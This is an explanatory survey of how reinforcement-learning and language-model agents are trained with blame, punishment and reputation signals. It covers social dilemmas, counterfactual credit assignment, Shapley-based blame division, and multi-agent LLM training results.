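# Training Learning Agents to Respond to Blame, Punishment and Reputation

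## Learning agents and the signals they can be sent

Members of a group use blame, punishment and reputation to respond to one another's conduct. Researchers now send the same signals to learning agents, which are programs that choose actions and adjust how they choose based on the rewards they receive. The aim is usually to get several agents that each seek their own reward to cooperate or follow a shared rule. Most experiments use simple simulated games. Some newer ones use language-model agents, whose actions are chosen by a large language model that reads a text description of the agent's situation.

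Among people, blame regulates conduct. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue that communities link following norms to things people already want, such as status and good relations, and that blame is a key way of making that link. They suspect that people blame intentional violations strongly, and accidents only if they were preventable, because those are the acts a person can most control. In *Minimalist Blame*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2025) argues instead that the point of blame, at its best, is to get the wrongdoer to grasp what the act meant, and so repair a moral understanding between the two parties. On her view, blame need not impose anything worse than remorse. Blame still has drawbacks for the critic and the community as well as the wrongdoer, and *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that these drawbacks are why people demand evidence from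 blamers.

Designers of machines mostly want the part of blame that regulates behavior. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every social situation, and Briggs, in *Blame, What is it Good For?*, proposes concern for others' blame as a fallback where no agreed standard exists. A robot that raises false alarms loses the trust its later plans depend on, and Briggs would have the robot count that loss as lost reward. This regulates the robot through the reward it expects to lose, with no obvious counterpart to Fricker's remorse.

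### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's policy as the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The agent adjusts its policy to raise its return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting less. A reward that arrives n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

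A robot at a junction can turn left or right. Turning left gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode. Turning right gives no reward, but leads to a room where the next step gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from turning right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so turning right is better. With γ = 0.05, the return is only 0.5, so turning left is better.

The robot does not know these figures at the start. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates Q(o, a), one for each observation o and action a, and corrects the relevant entry after every step:

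Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is what the agent observes next, "max" takes the highest estimate available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry for turning right is 2, the best entry in the room beyond is 10, and α = 0.1. One trip changes the entry to 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 9 − 2) = 2.7. A second trip brings it to 3.33, and with enough trips it approaches 9. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. Otherwise it would never correct a wrong estimate of an action it had stopped taking.

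### Two games in which selfish learning goes wrong

In the donation game each player may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With b = 5 and c = 1, and both players choosing at once, an agent's reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If two learners start by choosing at random, cooperation averages 1.5 and defection 2.5, so both tables drift towards defection. As they do, each agent's partner gives less often. Neither learner makes an error at any step, but each ends up earning 0 when it could have earned 4 if both had cooperated.

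The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of k players may contribute c to a pot, the game multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 and smaller than k, and everyone gets an equal share. With four players, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 2, each player gains 1 if everyone contributes. If one player holds back while the other three contribute, that player gains 1.5 and the others gain 0.5 each. If nobody contributes, nobody gains anything. Richer environments have this structure too. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports earlier tests by Hughes and colleagues of Clean Up, a video game in which players must maintain a shared resource. Trained agents did better when all cooperated than when all defected, but a lone defector among four cooperators did better still.

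Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, show that in the one-shot donation game mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner is making its best reply. They also found that if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.55 for the numbers above, learners that start with high enough estimates settle into cooperating most of the time, even though defection would still give them a higher payoff. They do so because they explore too little and their estimates are biased. Experimenters commonly set ε at 0.1 or less, so a simulation can produce cooperation that no social signal caused.

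When agents meet repeatedly, one that defects today may lose its partner's help tomorrow. Geng and colleagues derive how much the agents must value the future (γ) for cooperation to be stable. A policy of cooperating until the partner defects, and defecting ever after, can be stable when γ > c/b, here 0.2, though it breaks down when γ is large and exploration is rare. The more robust policy of cooperating after both players made the same choice, and defecting after they differed, needs γ > c/(b − c), here 0.25. Both thresholds are low, but stability only means that learners will stay in an outcome once they reach it. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained agents that could see both players' last moves, and began each game as though both had just cooperated. The agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation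 the better choice whatever the partner did, and a game with those payoffs is no longer a dilemma. The paper's explanation is that constant defection is a simple policy which learners can reach from many starting points, while conditional cooperation is harder to find. Much of the interest in social signals is in whether they can help learners find it.

### Blame, sanction and reputation

Suppose agent A empties a pond that several agents share. If agent B judges that A, and not a drought, is responsible for the loss, B blames A. If B then takes a point from A, or marks A in a way others can see, B imposes a sanction, which is a penalty or visible mark of disapproval given to an agent for what it did. If agent C can later look up A's conduct before deciding whether to trade with A, then A has a reputation.

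Blame, punishment and reputation can each easily occur without the others. B may blame A but take no action. A careless referee may fine an agent that never went near the pond. A reputation may rest on a rival's gossip, and how any act changes a reputation depends on an assessment rule that somebody had to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) separates interpersonal blame from mere causal responsibility, as when a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. A program can work out causal responsibility from a record of events and a model of what would otherwise have happened. For interpersonal blame, Malle and colleagues say, people also ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If it did, they ask what its reasons were; if it did not, they ask whether it should and could have prevented the harm. Malle and colleagues also distinguish blame from a judgment of wrongness,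 which is about an act and can stand without further support ("it's just wrong"). Deducting a point for every act of a listed type is closer to a judgment of wrongness than to blame.

Sanctions also hold norms in place. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, general across a community of strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite. They count approval as a sanction. The definition does not require the behaviour to be good, and they note that the same mechanism can stabilise bad behaviour, so an agent that has learned a norm perfectly may have learned a harmful or pointless one.

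### How a signal gets into a learner

The Q-learning formula has few places where a signal could enter. The most direct is the reward r. If a defector in the donation game always pays a fine of 3, defection earns 2 or −3 instead of 5 or 0, and cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 would have this effect, provided every defection is fined. The agent can also generate the deduction itself as an intrinsic reward, for instance through a term that falls when it has harmed another.

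Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, also use reputation to change the reward an agent learns from, though they present their model as a change to how agents learn and contrast it with work in which reputation modifies payoffs. In their equations, the average reputation of an agent's neighbours sets how much weight the agent's reward gives to the neighbours' payoffs and how much to its own. The game's payoffs and the Q-learning rule stay the same.

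A signal can instead be something the agent observes. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), agents play a donation game in which one gives and the other receives, and each agent keeps separate table entries according to its partner's reputation and its relation to that partner. Observing reputation lets an agent learn to treat partners in good standing differently from the rest, but a partner's bad reputation does not itself lower the observer's reward.

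Those habits then make an agent's reputation matter to it, because they change how others treat it. The effect is indirect in the same model, because giving by itself can only lower the giver's estimate of giving. With α = 0.1 and c = 1, an entry of 0 drops to −0.1. The estimate recovers only if another agent later gives to the giver, which then credits the gift to its last act as a donor. If that act was giving, then with b = 5 the entry becomes 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 5 = 0.41. This attribution is an assumption of the model, and the agent makes it even when the act had nothing to do with the gift. If the agent defected after giving but before receiving the gift, it credits defection instead.

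Finally, a signal could change an agent's update rule without changing its rewards. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show that the update rule can strongly affect whether agents cooperate, although their model includes neither blame nor reputation. They simulated 2,500 agents playing a repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another for after its partner defected, and at every step it shifted both in the direction that most increased its own payoff. When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs were close to the group's maximum.

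The cause is timing. In both populations the agents first stop forgiving defection. An agent gains by cooperating only with partners whose probability of cooperating is more than c/b higher after it cooperates than after it defects. Where learning rates vary, the slow learners still return cooperation when the population reaches its unforgiving stage, and there are enough of them that everyone else gains by cooperating more. A social signal that slowed some agents' learning might therefore promote cooperation as much as a fine would, though the experiment does not test such a signal.

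A single event often affects agents in several of these ways. A public fine lowers the reward of the agent that pays it, gives bystanders information, and may change how they treat that agent next time.

### What it means for an agent to respond

The claim that an agent "responds to punishment" can mean three different things. The agent may change its conduct after being sanctioned itself. It may learn from sanctions given to others, and avoid an act for which it has never been sanctioned. Or it may keep to the changed conduct even when no sanction follows because the referee has left or nobody is watching. Ordinary Q-learning from r produces the first almost by definition. To learn from others' sanctions, an agent must observe them and have some way of applying them to itself. Briggs concedes that his own proposal is limited in producing conduct that outlasts the sanction, because a robot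 concerned only with what its group thinks has no reason to avoid an act the group does not mind.

Continued cooperation after punishment ends is also easy to misread, because it may only reflect outdated estimates. Suppose a learner's partner always cooperates, and the learner is fined 3 for each defection until its estimates settle at 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. When the fine is removed, defection is worth 5 again, but the agent can learn this only by defecting. With α = 0.1, it needs 11 tries before its estimate for defection passes 4, and with ε = 0.1, it makes about one such try in 20 rounds. It therefore keeps cooperating for roughly 220 rounds after the fine ends. An experimenter who stopped after 100 rounds would wrongly conclude that a norm had outlasted its enforcement.

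A language-model agent can change its behaviour in response to feedback without any change to the model itself. Training on rewards alters the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and the effect carries over into later conversations. Feedback can also be put in the context, the text the model reads before it acts, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model that reads "the others fined you last round" may well cooperate in the next one, but if the line is deleted, the old behaviour should return. Saving the line to a memory file lets the model read it again, but still does not change the weights.

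Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only feedback of this second kind in *CoopEval*. They told six language-model agents to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, including the public goods game. When they added reputations, the prompt listed what a co-player did in the last three rounds, and no model's weights changed. Without reputations or any other mechanism, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time, and the average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The study also simulates users switching to whichever models earn most, which lowers this average to 0.02. The average falls because the more cooperative models lose their share of the population, without any model learning.

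## Calculating who is to blame for an outcome

An agent learns something useful from a fine only if its conduct affected the outcome. In a team, it is hard to fine only the agents whose conduct did. If several agents share one reward, each receives the same low reward after a failure, including any that acted well. Credit assignment is the task of working out each agent's contribution to a shared result, and blame is the part of it that deals with losses.

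Suppose two agents look after a workshop. Agent A sometimes leaves a can of solvent open, and agent B sometimes leaves a heater on. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong. An open can on its own spoils solvent worth 4, and a heater left on does no harm on its own. Together they start a fire that brings the total loss to 10. One night both agents are careless, and the designer wants to give each agent a number to learn from.

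### The difference an agent made

Most methods start from a counterfactual, which is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 on this comparison. For an agent that did a when it could have done a′, they first ask how much more likely a made the bad outcome:

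δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then make an allowance for what the alternative would have cost the agent:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of those costs. The larger N is, the less a high cost reduces blame. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternatives a′. If leaving the heater on raises the probability of a fire from 0.1 to 0.8, turning it off would have cost 3, and N = 10, the blameworthiness is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The cost term covers cases such as Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him much.

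Blame can be calculated from probabilities other than the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that the drive is safe, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe that a drug is harmless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge both by the beliefs they ought to have had. A designer can likewise judge a learning agent using a better model of the world than the agent's own estimates. The definition leaves out intention, which people care about a great deal when they blame each other. Under this definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though they aimed to save the five.

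### Leave-one-out blame

For training, designers often drop the probabilities and costs and compare rewards directly. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent alone had done something else:

D = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

In this formula, s is the state, u is all the agents' actions, u₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. Leave-one-out blame is D with the sign reversed. In the workshop, the natural default is to be careful. If A had closed the can, the loss would have been 0 instead of 10, so A's blame is 10. If B had turned off the heater, the loss would have been 4, so B's blame is 6. The blame totals 16, which is more than the harm, because the fire needed both mistakes and the 6 it added to the loss counts against each agent.

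This double counting does not harm learning, because the second term of D does not depend on what agent i did. Any change in the agent's action that raises D therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. The idea goes back at least to 1999, when *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* described a "wonderful life utility", the change in the whole system's payoff if the agent had never existed. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* later argued that rewards of this kind stay aligned with the team's objective and depend more on the agent's own action than the shared reward does, so the agent learns from a less noisy signal.

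In practice somebody has to compute a reward for something that never happened, which usually takes a simulator, and somebody has to pick the default action. "Be careful" is an obvious default in the workshop, but a soldier in the middle of a battle has no such obvious choice. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method known as COMA. During training, a central network called a critic learns to estimate the return Q that follows from any combination of actions. Each agent's signal, or advantage, is then

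advantage = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′))

where the sum runs over every action u′ that agent i might have taken, weighted by the probability π(u′) that its current policy gives to that action. The agent's own usual behaviour replaces the default.

Suppose A has left the can open one night, and B leaves the heater on half the time. Q is −10 if B is careless and −4 if B is careful, so the baseline is −7. Carelessness gets an advantage of −3 and care gets +3. With a shared reward, B would receive −4 for being careful, a penalty for A's mistake. On nights when A is careful, B's choice changes nothing, so its advantage is 0 either way. Since the baseline is the same whichever action B takes, subtracting it removes noise without changing the average direction in which B's policy moves.

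Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit had its own policy and a limited view. COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods that train policies with a critic, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole game. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats COMA as the standard example of a widely used family of methods.

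Leave-one-out blame is too low when more agents misbehave than the harm requires. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen at a lake whose fish will die out if 10 or more of them overfish. Each expects that at least 10 others will, and all 100 overfish. No fisherman could have prevented the loss alone, so each gets almost no blame, although together they destroyed the stock. A learner in that position gets no signal to overfish less.

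### Dividing blame within a group

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame before dividing it. They compare the actual situation with those the fishermen could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by agreeing on fines for overfishing, and allow for how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group's blame is high if an agreement would have been easy to reach and effective, and close to 0 if no two fishermen speak the same language.

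To divide the total they use the Shapley value, a formula from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the agents become careless one at a time, in random order, and charge each agent with the harm it adds when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average charge over all orders. If v(S) is the harm when only the agents in group S are careless, and there are n agents in all, then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

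where the sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i. In the workshop there are two orders. If A goes first, A adds 4 and B adds 6. If B goes first, B adds 0 and A adds 10. The averages are 7 for A and 3 for B, and they sum to the harm of 10. In the fishing example, if the fishermen are all alike, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern use a 1985 theorem by Young to show that the Shapley value is the only formula for dividing a group's blame among its agents that meets three conditions. The agents' shares must sum to the group's blame, renaming the agents must change nothing, and an agent that adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another must receive at least as much blame in the first. Not everyone would accept the requirement that the shares sum to the group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper,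 who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no one can divide among the ingredients. On that view, the requirement is a mistake because some group blame has no individual shares.

A member's share of the blame also depends heavily on the beliefs attributed to that member. In another example, five members of a seven-person committee vote down a bill that all seven would like to see pass. One of the five believes that each colleague has a 60% chance of voting yes, that some lobbying is possible at modest cost, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073. Her share rises to 0.120 if changing her vote would cost only 500. If she thinks lobbying is less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but her share rises slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote matters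 more when persuasion is weak. Even a member who votes yes gets a share of 0.022, since she could have lobbied the others harder.

The Shapley value divides the whole harm among the agents, but its charges can be too low to deter carelessness. Suppose that B has left the heater on and that leaving the can open saves A effort worth 8. A's carelessness adds 10 to the harm, more than A saves, so A ought to stop. A Shapley charge of 7 still leaves A better off being careless, but a leave-one-out charge of 10 makes carelessness a loss for A. Charges must sum to the harm if the designer wants to share out a repair bill. To change behaviour, the designer needs to charge each agent for the whole difference it makes, even if the total then exceeds the harm.

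### Desirable properties that conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study this conflict in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They consider teams that act over many steps, and define the team's loss as the gap between the best return it could have achieved and the return it did achieve. They list properties that a method for dividing the loss might have:

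- Validity: total blame never exceeds the loss.
- Efficiency: total blame equals the loss.
- Rationality: no subgroup's blame exceeds what that subgroup could have recovered by acting better while everyone else stayed the same.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent whose improvement would never have helped any subgroup gets none.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions, and does not fall as they grow.
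- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame does not rise when it switches to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.
- Blackstone consistency: an agent's blame does not rise merely because its judge is unsure how the agents behave.

They compare five methods. Marginal contribution is a form of leave-one-out blame that replaces an agent's policy with its best possible one. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every subgroup equal weight. Average participation, their own proposal, takes each subgroup's avoidable loss, splits it equally among the members who matter to the result, and averages over subgroups. Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as the rationality condition allows. Applied to the workshop fire, the formulas give:

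| Method | Blame for A | Blame for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Banzhaf index | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Average participation | 5 | 3.67 | 8.67 |
| Max-efficient rationality | between 4 and 10 | the rest | 10 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. A small example shows how the Shapley value fails. A team scores 10 if both agents follow a fast plan and 3 if only the second agent does. If the second agent follows a safe plan, the team scores 5 whatever the first agent does. The first agent never manages the fast plan, so the second agent's best choice is the safe one. Its Shapley blame is then 2.5, but it would have been only 1 had it followed the fast plan. The formula gives weight to how well the agent would have done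 with a better partner, so the agent gets more blame for adapting to the partner it has. Blame based on marginal contribution is 0 for the safe plan and 2 for the fast one, so training on it would favor the better choice.

The same fault appeared in a simulation where two agents controlled one figure on a grid with hazardous squares. One agent steered, sometimes badly, and the other could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The experimenters varied how accurately the overriding agent predicted its partner's mistakes. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned that agent the least blame when its predictions were correct. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so a learner that minimised its blame under either would have a reason to act on inaccurate predictions about its partner.

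Marginal contribution has the opposite weakness. In a second simulation, four agents moved through a graph and earned a reward only if at least m of them chose a certain action, which none of them ever did. With m = 1, any agent could have secured the reward alone, so each was blamed for the whole loss. With m = 2, no agent could have secured it alone, so marginal contribution assigned all four a blame of 0, as with the fishermen. The total Shapley blame equalled the loss in every case, while average participation assigned less blame as the task required more coordination. A designer choosing a method therefore has to decide whether the agents' main problem is individual carelessness or failure to coordinate.

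All these calculations assume that the judge knows each agent's policy, but usually the judge has only an estimate from past behaviour. When Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the Shapley formula to such estimates, it typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the error in the estimates. They based their remedy on the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For each agent, the judge considers every policy that fits the evidence and uses the one that makes that agent's blame smallest. No agent then gets more blame than it deserves, but total blame shrinks as uncertainty grows. The cautious version of marginal contribution blamed no one even when the errors were fairly small. The cautious version of average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge,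 although the cautious Shapley value still assigned more blame in total. Caution is a drawback in training, because an agent that is never penalised has no reason to improve. It also protects agents only against honest error in the estimates, not against a rival's false accusations.

### Charging an agent only for harm it caused

Sometimes an agent does something harmful that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. An unsafe spot is easier to reach, but a campfire there will burn the forest down. A pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. Leave-one-out blame for the unsafe campfire is 0, although most people would blame Albert for lighting it.

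Herlau (2022) uses this dilemma in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*. The agent receives a reward of 10 for camping safely, 20 for camping unsafely and −100 if the forest burns. The forest always burns in the end, so the returns are −90 for safe camping, −80 for unsafe camping and −100 for not camping. A learner that maximises reward will therefore camp unsafely and burn down the forest.

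Herlau changes the reward so that the agent pays only for harm it actually caused. The test of causation looks for a suitable contingency in which the harm would have depended on the act. If the pyromaniac had stayed at home, the forest would have burned after an unsafe campfire and survived otherwise, so the unsafe campfire counts as a cause. By the same reasoning the pyromaniac's act is a cause too, and the learner has to find out which of the two causes it can influence. Simple frequencies mislead it here. If the agent burns the forest first, the episode ends before the pyromaniac arrives, and it looks as though the agent had prevented arson. The method therefore measures how far an action brings an event forward in time:

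blame = 1 − T(action) / T(longest delay)

T(action) is the estimated number of steps until the event after the agent's action, and T(longest delay) is the longest the agent could have put the event off. If an action cuts the wait from 10 steps to 1, the agent's blame for the event is 0.9. The agent's penalty is −100 times its highest blame for any actual cause. An agent that could have delayed the pyromaniac but did not would also get some blame under this formula.

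In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each step. The modified learner and an ordinary Q-learner were each trained from scratch 50 times. The ordinary learner settled on unsafe camping, with an average return of −80.0 in the original rewards, while the modified learner settled on safe camping, with an average of −90.0. The modified learner's estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. In a noisier version, where actions sometimes failed, the estimates were 0.741 and 0.016, and the modified learner still camped safely.

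The method works in the one small problem on which Herlau tested it, but it needs a designer to supply a model of what can cause what. It also depends on a moral judgment that some people would reject. The forest burns either way, so the responsible agent gives up 10 points of comfort only to avoid being a cause of the fire. Someone who cares only about results would call that a waste. The habit is still worth having if the agent will later camp in forests without a pyromaniac, or if it might be wrong that the harm was coming anyway.

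### Teams of language models

Credit assignment is harder in teams of language models, because their members exchange long and varied texts and often receive a single score at the end. There is still little research on this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 credit-assignment methods published for language models up to July 2026, and only 4 of them deal with several agents.

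*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theoretical scheme and reports no experiments. Its example is a team with a planner, a database agent and an analyst. When the team succeeds, each agent's reward is its Shapley value, which can be negative if the team does better without it. To find out how the team would have done without the planner, the scheme would replay the conversation up to the planner's first turn, replace the planner with a fixed stand-in, and let the other agents write new messages from there.

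The scheme then divides an agent's credit φ among its k messages. A judge, which may itself be a language model, gives each message a label s of +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthered or worked against the agent's overall contribution. The message's reward is

φ × [ 1/k + λ (s − average s) ]

where λ, at most 0.5, sets how much the labels matter. With φ = 0.6, three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, and λ = 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. They sum to 0.6, so the judge can shift credit between an agent's messages but cannot create any.

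When the team fails outright, there is no reward to divide, so the scheme looks for the first message that put the team off course. It would train the agent responsible to prefer a better message at that point, and it assesses later messages separately so that an agent trying to repair the damage isn't blamed for it. The scheme uses binary search, checking the conversation up to its halfway point, then up to the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. This is fast, but it reliably finds the first error only if, once the conversation up to some point fails the check, every longer stretch from the start fails too. A successful repair followed by a second error could lead the search to the wrong message.

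Yang and colleagues also argue that an agent gets almost no credit under the Shapley value for copying a teammate's work. This is true if the copier could do nothing without the original. If either agent could have done the job alone, each gets half the credit. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of such a split, in which two members of a team report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. If each member is rewarded for its own success, the first two both receive the full reward for one finding. If all share a team reward, the third receives as much as they do. The Shapley value splits credit for the finding between the first two and counts each wrong claim against the member that made it.

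Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for every possible subgroup, which means 8 results for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Sampling random orders of agents takes less computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of tool-using models with a reward that combines the team's accuracy, each agent's Shapley-style marginal credit and a score for how it used its tools. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, still describes this approach as requiring too much computation for teams of the size that industry uses.

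*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the leave-one-out method, which needs less computation. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning about a mathematics problem, and another, the Solver, reads it and answers. The Solver also answers the problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the joint answer's score minus the solo answer's score, so it gets no credit when the Solver is right both with and without its text, and gets blame when its text turns a right answer into a wrong one. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores.

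The teams trained on 7,500 problems from a collection called MATH. Li and colleagues compared them with untrained pairs and with pairs that learned from a shared reward. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a test of the same kind as the training problems, and on AMC23, a set of competition questions:

| Model | MATH500, untrained | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
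|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B base | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Across all five tests, counterfactual credit did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. The gains on MATH500 were consistent but small (1 to 2.2 points), and each figure comes from a single training run. Counterfactual credit also used extra computation to score the solo answers, and the shared-reward teams did not get the same budget. With a different training algorithm, a team of OLMo 3 7B models scored lower on MATH500 with counterfactual credit (84.4) than with a shared reward (87.0). Overall, the results modestly support individual blame, but most of the improvement over the untrained pairs came from training on any reward.

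The gains may be small partly because the Thinker contributes little in this setting. Removing it from three of the trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Assigning blame can only help to the extent that it identifies differences between agents, so a team with more distinct roles might benefit more.

Li and colleagues also tried having each model score itself and its partner, then using the scores to slightly adjust each model's reward for the final answer. A model with a high score gains more after a success and loses more after a failure. This did about as well as counterfactual credit, with mixed results across tests, but it lets each model influence its own reward.

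A text log may not be enough to settle who deserves blame. Zhang proves that such a log can fail to show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent runs a check on half of its jobs, exactly those with some hidden feature, and every job succeeds. The checks may have saved jobs that would otherwise have failed. Or they may have made no difference to those jobs, and would have ruined the others had the agent run them there. The log is the same in both cases, but the average effect of checking is +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to restore the same starting state, including whatever the log leaves out, and try both actions. Replaying the text of a conversation, as Yang and colleagues propose, does not always restore that state.

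### One designer, one objective

All these methods measure blame against a single objective chosen for the whole team. Foerster and colleagues' agents share one reward, Triantafyllou and colleagues measure loss by one joint return, and Li and colleagues leave unreliable or adversarial partners to future work.

In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a designer who controls both players can solve the dilemma with a difference reward. Giving raises the players' combined payoff by 4, so the designer sets each learner's reward to 4 for giving and 0 for keeping, and both learn to give. This works because the new reward replaces the learner's own payoff, which giving lowers by 1. If the learners belong to rival owners, neither owner has a reason to accept the replacement. Even if a calculation shows that one player's refusal lowered the combined payoff by 4, that player will keep refusing, because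 the calculated loss is not part of its reward. For blame to restrain it, another agent must be able to lower its payoff when it refuses, for instance by punishing it.

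## Punishment as a cost to the learner

A fine lowers the learner's reward even if the learner doesn't know who imposed it or why. Whether it changes the learner's behavior depends first on simple arithmetic.

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, other agents catch a fraction q of violations, and each violation they catch costs the violator a fine F. On average, breaking the rule then earns g − qF more than keeping it, so punishment deters when

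qF > g

If a learner gains 3 by breaking a rule and is fined 10 when caught, a detection rate of 20% gives an expected fine of 2. The learner still gains 1 on average by breaking the rule. At 40%, the expected fine is 4, and the learner loses 1 on average. The break-even rate is 30%. If detection can't rise above 20%, a fine of more than 15 would also make breaking the rule a loss on average.

Punishers also sometimes fine agents that kept the rule. If this happens with probability w, the condition for compliance becomes (q − w)F > g, because keeping the rule lowers an agent's expected fine by only (q − w)F. With q at 40% and w at 15%, that reduction is 2.5, and breaking the rule is again more rewarding than keeping it. The condition applies to an agent that maximises its average reward. Language-model agents do not always do this, and even simple reinforcement learners do so only roughly.

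### Threats and teachers

In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz ask how a designer who controls only some of the agents in a shared environment could influence the rest. In their example, robots in a warehouse return every tool after use, until a new robot arrives that was designed to save time by leaving tools lying around. They model such conflicts as a game between two agents. If both keep the rule, each gets 2. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both break it, each gets −5.

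The agents' designer programs some of them to respond to a violation by playing the violating move from then on. A violator gains 8 whenever it meets an agent that only keeps the rule, and loses 7 whenever it meets a punisher. The threat therefore works if there are more than 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary rule-keepers, so punishers must be in the majority. If the newcomer's designer knows about the threat and can calculate that violations lose on average, nobody breaks the rule and the punishers never have to act.

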